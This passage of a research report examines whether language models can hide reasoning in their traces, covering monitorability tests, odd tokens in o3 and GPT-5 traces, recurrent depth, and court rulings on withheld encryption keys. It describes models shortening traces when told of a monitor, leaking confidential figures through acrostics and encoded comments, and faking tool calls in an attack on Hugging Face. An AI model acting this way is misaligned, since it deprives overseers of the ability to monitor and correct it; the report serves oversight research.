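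Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning was harder to monitor. According to Forkast, the control score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Gizmodo quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that simply telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately.

None of this shows that Astra can reason steganographically. Avoiding a word is much easier than calculating inside a text about something else, and a shorter trace has less room for hidden content. But Schulz and colleagues listed poor control as one of three possible reasons why nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and that reason is now much weaker. The other two are that training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning and that the skill is hard to learn.

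Developers can also make traces less informative unintentionally, through training that gives models more control over their reasoning. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found this in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* after training models to reason in the voices of different characters, although hidden tasks that required written reasoning remained easier to detect.

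### From "could not be elicited" to "cannot"

Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what models can do, because they made learning as easy as they could. They told the models what to do, chose simple problems and, in most of the reinforcement learning, rewarded every correct value. A model that fails under these conditions seems unlikely to pick up the skill by accident.

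But their own data show how easily a test can miss an ability. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never mastered five hidden steps through reinforcement learning, yet fine-tuning taught it nine steps of a harder problem with the same kind of formatting. During fine-tuning, the model got no test sequences entirely right until step 4,300, and fewer than 10% until about step 9,500. Its score then rose above 90% within about 900 steps. An auditor who had stopped at step 5,000, after ten times the training that messaging required, would have reported that the model couldn't learn the task. Several of the failures in the table come from runs that stopped at about that multiple.

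How much this matters depends on how the auditor thinks a code might have arisen. Fine-tuning worked because a program supplied thousands of correctly encoded answers, and ordinary training data are unlikely to contain anything similar. The failures under reinforcement learning are more relevant to a code that emerged by accident, and for most kinds of text they should considerably lower the auditor's prior that one exists. They should hardly reassure him if he suspects that someone trained the model to hide its reasoning.

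The choice of models is another weakness. The researchers could afford to train only small and mid-sized models, and tested the leading ones with prompts alone, which is the weakest method. On the packing problem, the more capable models succeeded where others failed. Claude models often refused to attempt the other tasks, so the researchers left them out, but refusing does not show that the models were unable to do the tasks. There may also be an easy code for ordinary prose that nobody has thought to test, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

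An auditor might be able to test for the skill without knowing the code. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, a December 2026 paper by Shiromani and three co-authors, proposed looking at transfer, the effect of what a model has already learned on how it learns something new. The step counts above suggest why this could work. If Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had secretly learned to reason in one hidden code, it might learn a second in far fewer than 10,200 steps, because it would already be able to calculate and conceal its reasoning at the same time.

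Such a result would be hard to interpret, because models with no known history of hidden reasoning can learn at very different speeds. On the running total, Inkling-Small needed 3,000 steps, while Lightning-30B hadn't succeeded after 21,000. A model that learned quickly might simply be a fast learner, so the auditor would need to compare it with an earlier version of itself. A model that had learned one code might also have no head start with another. Skaf and colleagues' model extended its substitutions to new names, but that is a much smaller step than moving from one kind of code to another.

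Results from all of these methods quickly become outdated. Schulz and colleagues ran their prompting experiments in July 2026, and OpenAI released its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September. Schulz and colleagues recommend repeating the tests on each new generation of models, and looking for the cause if reasoning in hidden form suddenly becomes easy to learn.

Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning has roughly doubled each year. According to Forkast, Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat part of its internal processing before it writes the next token. A model that computes more internally has less need to store intermediate results in its trace, which makes a payload less likely. But the extra computation could also make steganographic reasoning easier to learn, if it is hard because a model has to do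 too many things within the computation for one token.

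## Strange reasoning traces from deployed models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the code or rewarded the model for using one. Commercial models have also written very strange traces without anyone asking them to. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) includes traces in which OpenAI's o3 strung together words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", sometimes repeating one several times. GPT-5, a later model, used some of the same words. In a trace METR published, GPT-5 was planning a program to train another model, and it wrote "Now overshadow", "Now sedation" and "Now Balanced" between readable steps such as "But we must ensure to maintain optimizer". Elsewhere it wrote stray quotation marks where the sentence needed a word.

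Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for illegible text in the traces of 14 reasoning models. The models other than Claude produced illegible traces followed by readable answers, and their traces became less legible on harder questions. When Jose forced a model to answer using only the legible parts of its trace, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seemed to help. But across repeated samples, legibility did not correlate with accuracy.

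The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the illegible parts held information, because deleting them also left the model fewer tokens to compute with and a trace unlike any it would normally write. The resampling result is equally hard to interpret. A model might write more gibberish on attempts that are going badly, which could cancel out any benefit from the gibberish.

### Four explanations

The strange words could be shorthand, habits left over from training, useful content that people happen to be unable to read, or a hidden message. Each explanation predicts something different:

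| Explanation | What would favour it | Has anyone observed this in a deployed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Readers can learn what the words stand for, and plain equivalents work as well | Partly. Readers can follow most compressed text, but nobody appears to have tested plain equivalents |
| Leftover habits | Swapping the words for filler of the same length makes no difference | No. The closest test used a research model and removed the whole trace |
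| Useful but unreadable content | Accuracy falls when strange words from another trace replace them | No. Researchers have deleted the words, which is a weaker test |
| Hidden message | The words track something the readable text leaves out, and changing one changes the answer as predicted | No |

Much of the odd text is ordinary English with words missing, which suggests that it is shorthand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) quotes a trace from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that reads "We need answer only. Need derive somehow but forbidden analysis". The card also reports that tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra compresses its reasoning more than Sol does and uses more phrases with unclear meanings. AISI could generally understand the traces, and it expects that context would explain some of the unclear phrases but not all. For instance, some refer to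 classification levels in OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity, which the reader hasn't seen. It is harder to imagine what "Now sedation" could abbreviate in a plan for a computer program.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) gives an example of the leftover habits that 1a3orn calls spandrels. Suppose a model evaluates loan applications, and reinforcement learning secretly rewards it for approving Canadians. Early on, it approves some by luck after writing about their income or education, and training reinforces that text along with the approval. The model eventually learns to recognise Canadians internally, but training doesn't discourage the text because writing it doesn't lower the reward.

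At Biddulph's request, Andy Arditi tested a model that he and others had trained in this way. When the model wrote a trace, it followed the secret rule 99.5% of the time. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the trace was mostly vestigial and attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format.

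That conclusion may be too generous. If guessing would be right half the time, the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. Either the unfamiliar format or a code could explain this loss. Biddulph mentions in a footnote that the model might write some indicator when an applicant is Canadian and consult it before answering. He regards this as internal reasoning "with extra steps", but an auditor would count the indicator as the payload. Arditi could have tested for such an indicator by swapping traces between Canadian and American applicants.

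Penalizing long traces is another way to distinguish habits from useful text. A commenter suggested that such a penalty would eliminate most useless words, and Biddulph agreed. Any strange words that remained would then be more likely to have a purpose. However, Biddulph warns that the penalty would also encourage a model to pack more reasoning into fewer words, and might create the kind of encoding the auditor is testing for.

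The vocabulary that o3 and GPT-5 share could be an inherited habit. Developers sometimes train a new model on its predecessor's traces. Anthropic, for example, used reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, to initialize the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6. If OpenAI did something similar, GPT-5 could have picked up "overshadow" even if the word never served a purpose in its reasoning. But a model could inherit a code in the same way, and then an auditor couldn't use the earlier model as a clean reference.

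The strange passages have room for a hidden message. The eight-word passage from o3 quoted at the start of this report contains "illusions" four times and four other words once each. If the model chose each word independently at those frequencies, the passage could hold about 16 bits, enough for a four-digit number. This shows only that a number would fit, and an auditor would still have to find a decoding rule that works on new traces.

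A trace about an unrelated subject isn't good evidence of a hidden message either. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra's trace described "sunlight crossing a wooden desk, a ceramic mug near the window", and it then gave the right answer. The question only requires the model to remember a name, so Astra had no reasoning steps to hide, even though the trace looks like ideal cover for steganographic reasoning.

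### What developers have looked for

Anthropic has tested its own models' ordinary traces for hidden content. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, it repeated Fabien Roger's retraining test, which compares a copy of a base model trained on original traces with a copy trained on paraphrased ones. Anthropic used 11,000 maths transcripts and a newer paraphraser that repeated fewer long passages from the originals. It tested both copies on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

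The two copies performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its maths traces is probably understandable to people. This is reasonable, but the word "most" is important. With 480 answers from each copy, chance could hide a gap of 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on how many problems the copies solved. Roger estimated that encoded content could be worth at most five times the gap. By that rough rule, the test could have missed encoded content worth 20 to 30 points.

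The traces came from a version of Opus 4.6 that hadn't finished training. Anthropic expects the final version to give similar results, because encoded reasoning would probably develop gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already complete. That seems plausible, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to reason steganographically quite suddenly during fine-tuning. Anthropic also disclosed that a technical error had let the content of the traces affect rewards in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes.

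We also can't learn much from the maths traces about how the model writes when it has something to conceal. In SHADE-Arena, an evaluation that gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its trace 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to a code, and a model can hide the side task by leaving it out of the trace.

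In April, Anthropic repeated the retraining test with 9,000 transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview and an internal maths benchmark. The two copies again performed very similarly. This time Anthropic added that the likely absence of encoded reasoning didn't mean the model always wrote down what a monitor would need to know.

The retraining test doesn't appear in two later Anthropic system cards, the July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model. Neither card has a section on encoded content. The September card instead has a section on how well the model can control what it writes in its trace. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at this and at completing side tasks undetected, and took the results as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic may have left out the retraining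 test partly because of the resources it takes, since it had described the test as resource-intensive. But a test of control can't replace the retraining test, because it measures how well a model can follow instructions about its writing and doesn't look for a code in what the model already writes.

OpenAI tests whether a model can hide its reasoning on request. For the Astra card, it gave models a programming task and a secret maths problem, and told them to hide the numerical answer in their code. It chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that the model couldn't work them out internally. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve when they weren't secret. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see its trace and actions detected the maths every time.

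OpenAI concludes in one place that it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, and in another that Astra lacks the ability. The first statement is safer. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier, and OpenAI reports no attempt to train the model to succeed. Schulz and colleagues found that models that failed when prompted could sometimes learn the skill through training. The test would also miss a code that Astra used spontaneously but couldn't produce on request.

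The same card does describe hidden messages in models' outputs. In OpenAI's runs of SHADE-Arena, Astra and Sol both leaked the same confidential financial figures while writing a conference report. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments in the web page's code. Sol hid them in acrostics, image captions, figure labels and the data attached to images. OpenAI calls Sol's methods steganography. Under the definitions used here, they are steganographic messaging because Sol was hiding figures that already existed.

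Google DeepMind publishes a different kind of check, the legibility scores for Gemini 4 Argon mentioned earlier. These scores would show a drift into text like o3's, but not an encoded message hidden in fluent prose.

### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers would struggle to repeat these tests on the leading commercial models, because developers usually withhold the raw traces and provide only summaries. AISI found that OpenAI's public interface failed to supply up to 80% of these summaries during long simulated cyberattacks by Astra. A complete set would help an overseer follow what a model was doing, but it would be of little use in a search for a code, because summarising changes the exact wording even more than ordinary paraphrasing does.

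Developers have a commercial reason to keep reasoning traces private, because competitors can use them for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's output. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying traces for this purpose. Withholding traces also makes safety work harder. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to.

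Selected evaluators get more access to reasoning traces. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to Sol's raw traces under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve what METR published. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and could see its traces on two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

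Two days is enough time to collect a lot of text, since Apollo ran 30,000 trials of one task alone, but other researchers still can't examine that text. Sato of METR said its published report on GPT-5 omitted some of the longer trace extracts, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. The public therefore knows that GPT-5 once wrote "Now sedation", but not how often it writes such things, on which tasks, or whether the same words recur when it reaches the same intermediate result. An auditor would need all of this to determine whether the odd wording is a code or just a habit.

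Anyone can read the raw traces of models with published weights and run the swapping and retraining tests on them. These tests might show which explanation is most common, but they couldn't settle what "illusions" meant in o3's traces, because another model's strange vocabulary may have a different origin.

### Astra and recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once before choosing the next token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes each token through some of its layers several times. It produces no text between passes, so it can do more computation per token that nobody can read as text.

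Astra still writes reasoning traces, so Kahn overstates the change in describing this as a method in which the final answer is the only readable output. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. A model that reuses layers may need to write down fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps that must run in sequence for each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that, on this measure, a model that runs 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once. Its author guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

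Pachocki's figure is reassuring about Astra's current settings, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the model might have a "dial", set low for now, that OpenAI could easily turn up. The academic evidence is mixed on whether models can use more loops than they were trained with. One small experimental model trained with up to 32 loops could use 64, while other designs became unreliable beyond their training limit. The largest published looped model uses only two. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

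OpenAI denies that recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak, then one of its alignment researchers, said that the decline in monitorability came from models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture isn't responsible for Astra's greater control over its trace, and finds that this control has risen along with the ability to work without a trace. OpenAI doesn't say there how much of the ability to work without a trace comes from recurrent depth.

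A rough calculation suggests that depth could matter. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Sol could solve half of maths problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, and Astra half of those that take 30.9 minutes, although it warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The increase is a little over three doublings. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that each doubling requires about 1.3 times as many layers. Depth alone would then explain the whole increase if Astra were about 2.3 times as deep as Sol.

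Pachocki's statement doesn't rule out that ratio, because Sol could be shallower than GPT-4 and Astra deeper. But the estimate of 1.3 is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Better training may well account for most of the improvement. Still, the calculation shows why we can't assume a factor of two in depth is small. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, has similarly argued that a limit on depth provides much assurance only if it is very low.

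### Auditing a model that writes less

OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning traces were shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and that this explained most of the decline in what a monitor could learn from them. With longer traces, the difference mostly disappeared. It remained in two evaluations because Astra's trace gave an independent-sounding reason for an answer that something in the prompt had influenced. Such a trace is misleading even without encoded content.

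An auditor may have little text to work with. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the trace detected every successful attack. When told that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor detected far fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no written reasoning. An auditor can rule out a payload in an empty trace but can't learn from it why the model acted as it did. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

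Shorter traces also weaken the tests for hidden content. If a model can solve a problem without its trace, destroying a code in the trace won't reduce its accuracy, so the retraining test will find nothing. AIME gives competitors three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. AISI estimates that Astra could solve many problems of that length with no written reasoning. Anthropic's test on AIME would therefore be much less informative for a model like Astra than it was for Opus 4.6. The auditor would need harder problems, like those OpenAI used in its test with secret maths.

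Greenblatt worries that a model with extensive internal reasoning could move its hidden messages out of the trace. In the Hugging Face incident, he says, the models faked tool calls, which are the recorded commands a model sends to other software. A more capable model could hide each real command inside a harmless-looking one, then have its own software extract the real command, run it, and disguise the result. The record of the model's actions would then contain the hidden commands, but the model might never write down its plan for hiding them.

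## How courts treat a withheld key

An auditor who suspects a payload but cannot read it may want to demand the key from whoever has it. Criminal courts have long dealt with such demands, because police often seize drives and phones they cannot decrypt. The owner may be hiding evidence, or the drive may contain only random filler. A court has to decide who must prove which is true, and what standard of proof applies.

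### Five terabytes of random characters

The Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, protected someone from forced decryption in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Duces Tecum Dated March 25, 2011* (2012). This was the first time an appellate court had done so, according to *U.S. v Doe*, a case summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case.

Sheriff's officers in Florida suspected a YouTube user of sharing explicit material involving underage girls. They traced some of the account's activity to three hotels and found that one guest, whom the court calls John Doe, had been registered at all three at the relevant times. In October 2010 officers searched his hotel room in California and seized two laptops and five external drives. FBI examiners copied more than five terabytes of data but could not open the encrypted parts.

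A grand jury ordered Doe to produce the decrypted contents of the drives. He refused, and also told the judge that he could not decrypt them. The judge jailed him for contempt in April 2011, and he stayed in custody until the appeals court ordered his release that December.

The government's main witness, forensic examiner Timothy McCrohan, testified that the drives were encrypted with TrueCrypt, which allows for hidden volumes. The government also produced an exhibit of meaningless characters and numbers, which it said was the encrypted form of the data it wanted. Doe, who had no lawyer, asked McCrohan on cross-examination whether a drive like this might hold nothing. McCrohan replied that an examiner would see random characters either way and "wouldn't know necessarily whether it was blank". The examiners had found two passwords, but neither revealed any data. When Doe asked why McCrohan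 thought some parts still held data, he answered, "We couldn't get into them, so we can't make that call."

TrueCrypt fills free space with random data, so the characters in the exhibit were about equally probable whether or not the drive held files, giving a likelihood ratio of about one. The Eleventh Circuit observed that "random characters are not files" and reached the same result without calculating a ratio.

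The government had also shown that the drives could hold about 20 million files. The judges replied that this capacity did not show that the drives held any files, just as a vault with room for mountains of incriminating documents can still be empty.

The judges also refused to infer from the encryption that Doe was trying to hide something. This would have been too generous to him if the government had only needed to show that files probably existed, since few people travel with five empty external drives. But the American rule against forced self-incrimination required the government to show that it already knew of the files.

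### How handing something over can be testimony

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government cannot compel anyone in a criminal case "to be a witness against himself". This protection covers only compelled communications that are both incriminating and testimonial, meaning that they convey a fact. Police can take a suspect's blood or make him give a handwriting sample, because neither requires him to tell them anything he knows. The files on Doe's drives, if there were any, were not protected either, because nobody had forced him to create them.

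Handing over files can itself convey facts. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), tax investigators demanded papers that accountants had prepared for several taxpayers, who had passed them to their lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised that anyone who obeys such a demand concedes that the papers exist, that he has them and that he believes they are the ones described. This is the basis of the act-of-production privilege, which can protect a person from having to hand something over even when its contents are not protected.

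The taxpayers in *Fisher* lost because these concessions gave the government no new information. Accountants usually keep such papers, and the investigators already knew who had prepared these and where they were. The justices called the papers' existence and location "a foregone conclusion". Under what is now called the foregone conclusion doctrine, the government can compel an act of production if it already knows every fact the act would convey.

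In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Supreme Court set a limit on the foregone-conclusion doctrine. Prosecutors had demanded 11 broad categories of documents from Webster Hubbell and received 13,120 pages. They had not known that these documents existed, but argued that any businessman would have general business and tax records. The Court ruled that an informed guess that someone has such records does not make their existence a foregone conclusion.

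The Eleventh Circuit thought Doe's case was much closer to *Hubbell*. By decrypting the drives, he would reveal that he knew of files on them, had access to them and could decrypt them. The government had not shown that it knew any of this. The government compared decryption to handing over the key to a strongbox, which a suspect can do without revealing his thoughts. The judges thought a password was more like the combination to a safe, since Doe would have to use the contents of his mind.

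To win, the government had to show with "reasonable particularity" that a file existed in some specified location, that Doe possessed it and that it was authentic. It didn't need to know the file's name.

Prosecutors had tried to avoid the problem by offering Doe limited immunity. They promised not to tell a jury that he had decrypted the drives, but reserved the right to use whatever they found. The judges rejected this because the files would be evidence derived from his compelled testimony. They cited another court's comparison with a murder suspect forced to say where the weapon is. Prosecutors can't then produce the weapon at his trial, even if they leave out how they found it. The government could have compelled Doe to decrypt the drives, if he was able to, by also promising not to use the contents against him, but that would have defeated the purpose of a case against him.

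The ruling did not establish that the drives were empty. It left that question open and decided who would lose while it remained open.

### Evidence from outside the drive

Prosecutors had won earlier cases where they had better evidence of what was on a drive. In *In re Boucher*, a 2009 federal case in Vermont, border officers inspected a laptop in a car arriving from Canada and found about 40,000 images, some with file names that suggested child pornography. At an agent's request, Boucher opened the encrypted part of the drive, and the agent saw several suspect images. Investigators later could not reopen that part. The judge ordered Boucher to produce the decrypted contents, because the agent had already seen that files existed.

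In *United States v. Fricosu* (2012), the evidence was a recorded telephone call in which the defendant said that the material investigators wanted was on her laptop, and confirmed it when asked again. The Eleventh Circuit distinguished both cases from Doe's because the government had known something about what was on the computers.

The Third Circuit's *United States v. Apple MacPro Computer*, decided in 2017, involved less direct evidence. Police in Pennsylvania had seized a Mac Pro and two encrypted external drives from a man whom the opinion also calls John Doe, but a later ruling names as Rawls. Examiners found the password for the computer but not for the drives. The computer's records indicated that he had downloaded thousands of files with the hash values of known child pornography. A hash value is a short string calculated from a file's contents and used to identify the file. The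 files were not on the computer, and investigators concluded that they were on the external drives. Rawls's sister told investigators that he had shown her hundreds of such images from those drives.

A magistrate judge decided that the existence of the files and Rawls's access to them were a foregone conclusion, and ordered him to decrypt the drives. The appeals court upheld the order but reviewed it only for obvious mistakes, because Rawls had not raised his constitutional objection at the right stage. Its ruling is therefore weaker support for the doctrine than a full review would have been.

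Rawls's lawyers at the Federal Community Defender Office disputed the strength of the evidence. In *Doe v. United States*, their petition to the US Supreme Court, they described the federal agent's affidavit as a second- and third-hand account of what local investigators and witnesses had said. The examiners had found only one image of interest on the computer itself, and a state judge had earlier refused to make Rawls enter the passwords. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

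All three courts relied on evidence of content from outside the encrypted data: an agent's observations, a suspect's words, or download records and a witness. Czeskis and colleagues looked for the same kind of evidence when they searched shortcuts and recovery files for traces of hidden volumes. An auditor of reasoning traces has no witness who has watched the model decode its own text, so he would have to get such evidence by experiment.

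### The files or only the password

The Third Circuit raised a further question in a footnote. Entering a password directly conveys only one fact, which is that the person knows it. The judges thought there was "a very sound argument" that this was the only fact the government needed to know in advance, but they did not have to decide. State supreme courts have since given different answers:

| State | What prosecutors or police wanted | What they must already know |
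|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2019 | The defendant to enter a phone password | That he knows the password, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Pennsylvania, 2019 | The defendant to disclose a computer password | No amount of knowledge is enough |
| Indiana, 2020 | The defendant to unlock her phone | That she knows the password, that files exist and that she possesses them |
| New Jersey, 2020 | The defendant to disclose phone passcodes | That the passcodes exist, that he has them and that they are authentic |
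| Illinois, 2023 | The defendant to enter a phone passcode | The same three facts about the passcode |
| Utah, 2023 | The suspect to tell a detective his passcode | No amount of knowledge is enough |

In *Commonwealth v. Jones* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found that prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the password to a locked phone. Police had found the phone in his trouser pocket, a witness said she had exchanged calls and messages with him on it, and about a month earlier he had given its number as his own when police booked him in another case. Prosecutors did not have to show what was on the phone, because the law on search warrants already required them to have probable cause to believe it held evidence, and the judges saw no reason to test the same point twice. A concurring judge would also have required prosecutors to know of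 particular evidence on the phone, since otherwise they could gain access to a vast store of personal data by proving only that someone knew the code.

The Massachusetts court said it did not ask for "reasonable particularity" because a person either knows a password or does not, whereas investigators can describe a document in more or less detail. A federal trial court in California had required "clear and convincing evidence" of that knowledge, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal standards. The Massachusetts court relied on its state's constitution to demand more. Its judges worried that a person ordered to enter a password he didn't know would inevitably fail and might go to jail. If judges ordered 100 people to enter passwords, and were correctly 90% confident that each one knew the password, about ten of those people would be unable to obey.

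In *People v. Sneed* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court compared a phone to a container and its passcode to a key. Entering the passcode shows that a person can unlock the phone, not what is on it. The court rejected the Indiana ruling, *Seo v. State*, for confusing unlocking a phone with producing the files on it. The Illinois argument is stronger on this point, since a passcode unlocks an empty phone just as well as a full one. The Indiana judges also had a practical concern that prosecutors might know of three files on a phone and get everything else with the passcode. According to the Illinois court, that is a reason to challenge the scope of the search warrant, not to refuse the passcode.

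Under *State v. Andrews*, New Jersey prosecutors can make a defendant disclose the passcode itself, whereas the Massachusetts ruling covers only entering a password.

Pennsylvania's judges took the opposite view in *Commonwealth v. Davis*, another case about a computer encrypted with TrueCrypt. Davis had told agents that his password was 64 characters long, that he and they both knew what was on the computer, and that giving them the password would only hurt him. This was strong evidence that a key existed and that he knew it. The judges still refused to order him to disclose it, because they thought the foregone conclusion doctrine applied only to business records and that extending it further would leave little of the privilege.

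The Utah Supreme Court's *State v. Valdez* (2023) treated a spoken passcode as ordinary testimony, so the foregone conclusion doctrine did not apply. It left open how to treat an order to unlock a phone without revealing the code. Valdez had refused to give a detective his code, and police never got into the phone. At his trial for kidnapping and assault, his former wife described friendly text messages between him and the alleged victim. Prosecutors suggested that she was lying and reminded the jury that he had declined to provide the code, which would have revealed the messages. The court found that this use of his refusal violated his right to remain silent, and it upheld the reversal of his conviction. In March 2024 the Utah Attorney General's Office asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing in *UT v. Valdez Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) that a passcode with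 no meaning of its own is not testimony.

Courts have similarly disagreed about fingerprints. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states decided that police could press a parolee's thumb to his phone, because this required no thought from him. In January 2025 the appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result in a case where agents had ordered a suspect to unlock a phone with his thumb. It reasoned that by obeying he had told them he controlled the phone and could open it.

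The difference between the two tests matters less when nobody knows whether anything is hidden. A phone's lock screen proves that a passcode exists, so prosecutors only have to show who knows it. TrueCrypt's random free space offers no such proof of a second password. A suspect could enter the password to the outer volume and claim that he had complied. To demand a second password, prosecutors would have to prove that a second volume existed, which is the question on which the government lost in 2012. Likewise, nothing in a reasoning trace written in ordinary prose shows that it has a key.

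### Where refusal is a crime

The United Kingdom makes it an offence to withhold a key. Under section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, an authority that lawfully holds encrypted data can serve a written notice on someone, usually after getting a judge's permission. The authority must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has the key, and there must be no other reasonably practicable way to get the data in readable form. The demand must also be necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime or protecting national security, and proportionate to that purpose.

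Section 50 normally lets the person choose between handing over the key and providing the data in readable form. Section 51 allows the authority to insist on the key itself only in special circumstances. Section 52 provides for contributions to the cost of complying. Section 53 makes it a crime to knowingly fail to comply, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

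Section 53 also sets out what happens if the person says he doesn't have the key. It relies on the distinction between a legal burden and an evidential burden. The party with the legal burden must convince the court by the end of the case or lose. In a criminal trial this is nearly always the prosecution, which must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant may have an evidential burden on some points, which means he only has to put forward enough evidence to make them real issues. The prosecution then has to disprove them.

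For example, suppose police film a man unlocking an encrypted laptop in January and serve a notice on him in June. If the prosecution proves that he had the key in January, the law presumes that he still had it in June. He might then testify that he changed the password in March, wrote it on a piece of paper and lost the paper. If his testimony is enough to raise the issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he still had the key after receiving the notice.

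A prosecutor who has only a disk of random characters cannot use the presumption, because it requires proof that the defendant once had a key. The Act also applies only to data that someone would need a key to access or read. This excludes random filler, which no key would make readable.

In *R v S and A* (2008), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered whether these notices violate the privilege against self-incrimination. Prosecutors accused S and A of helping a man to breach a control order, a set of restrictions on a terrorism suspect. When police entered the house the man had moved to, they found S in a room with a computer on which someone appeared to have typed part of an encryption key. Both defendants later received notices and refused to comply.

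The English judges compared an encryption key to the key to a locked drawer. Both the key and the contents existed independently of what the suspect wanted, so demanding the key did not generally violate the privilege against self-incrimination. They accepted that if the data were incriminating, the defendant's knowledge of the key might be too. Even then, they thought the demand was proportionate, and the trial judge could exclude evidence of how the prosecution obtained access if using it would be unfair. An American court would not go beyond asking whether the government already knew what the defendant would reveal, whereas the English judges weighed the harm to him against the public interest.

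Authorities used the power sparingly at first. In the year to March 2009, according to the Chief Surveillance Commissioner's annual report, they served 15 notices. Eleven people refused to comply, prosecutors charged seven of them, and courts convicted two. These numbers are too small to show how often the charges fail, especially since some cases may still have been in progress.

France also punishes refusal, under Article 434-15-2 of its penal code, with up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000, or five years and €450,000 if disclosing the key would have prevented a crime or limited its effects. The Constitutional Council upheld the article in 2018, on the interpretation that investigators must have identified the existence of encrypted data that may be connected with a crime, and must establish that the suspect knows the key. These requirements address both questions raised by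 a disk of random data. In 2022 France's highest criminal court confirmed that the code for a phone's lock screen can count as such a key if it gives access to encrypted data.

### Someone who says there is no key

The strongest protection for a person who says there is no key is that the government must prove something before he has to explain anything. None of these systems makes him prove that a key never existed. A British prosecutor must show that he once had a key, a French investigator must establish that he knows it, and an American court that applies the foregone conclusion doctrine requires the government to show that he can open the device. In Doe's case, the government had offered no evidence that he could open the drives or that he was the only person with access to them.

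Once there is good evidence that someone had the key, simply claiming to have lost it rarely succeeds. Rawls opened his phone for the police with three passwords, then entered several wrong ones for the external drives and said he could not remember the right ones. In American civil contempt proceedings, a person who says he is unable to obey an order must produce evidence of that. Rawls did not testify and called no witnesses. His sister testified that she had seen him enter passwords from memory, and a detective said that during the original search Rawls had refused to give his password because he wanted to keep the police out of his computer. He had not mentioned forgetting it. The Third Circuit upheld the contempt finding.

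The judge had jailed him until he complied, and he was still in custody more than four years later. In 2020 the appeals court ordered his release because a federal law limits the detention of an uncooperative witness to 18 months (Justia, *United States v. Apple Mac Pro Computer*, 2020).

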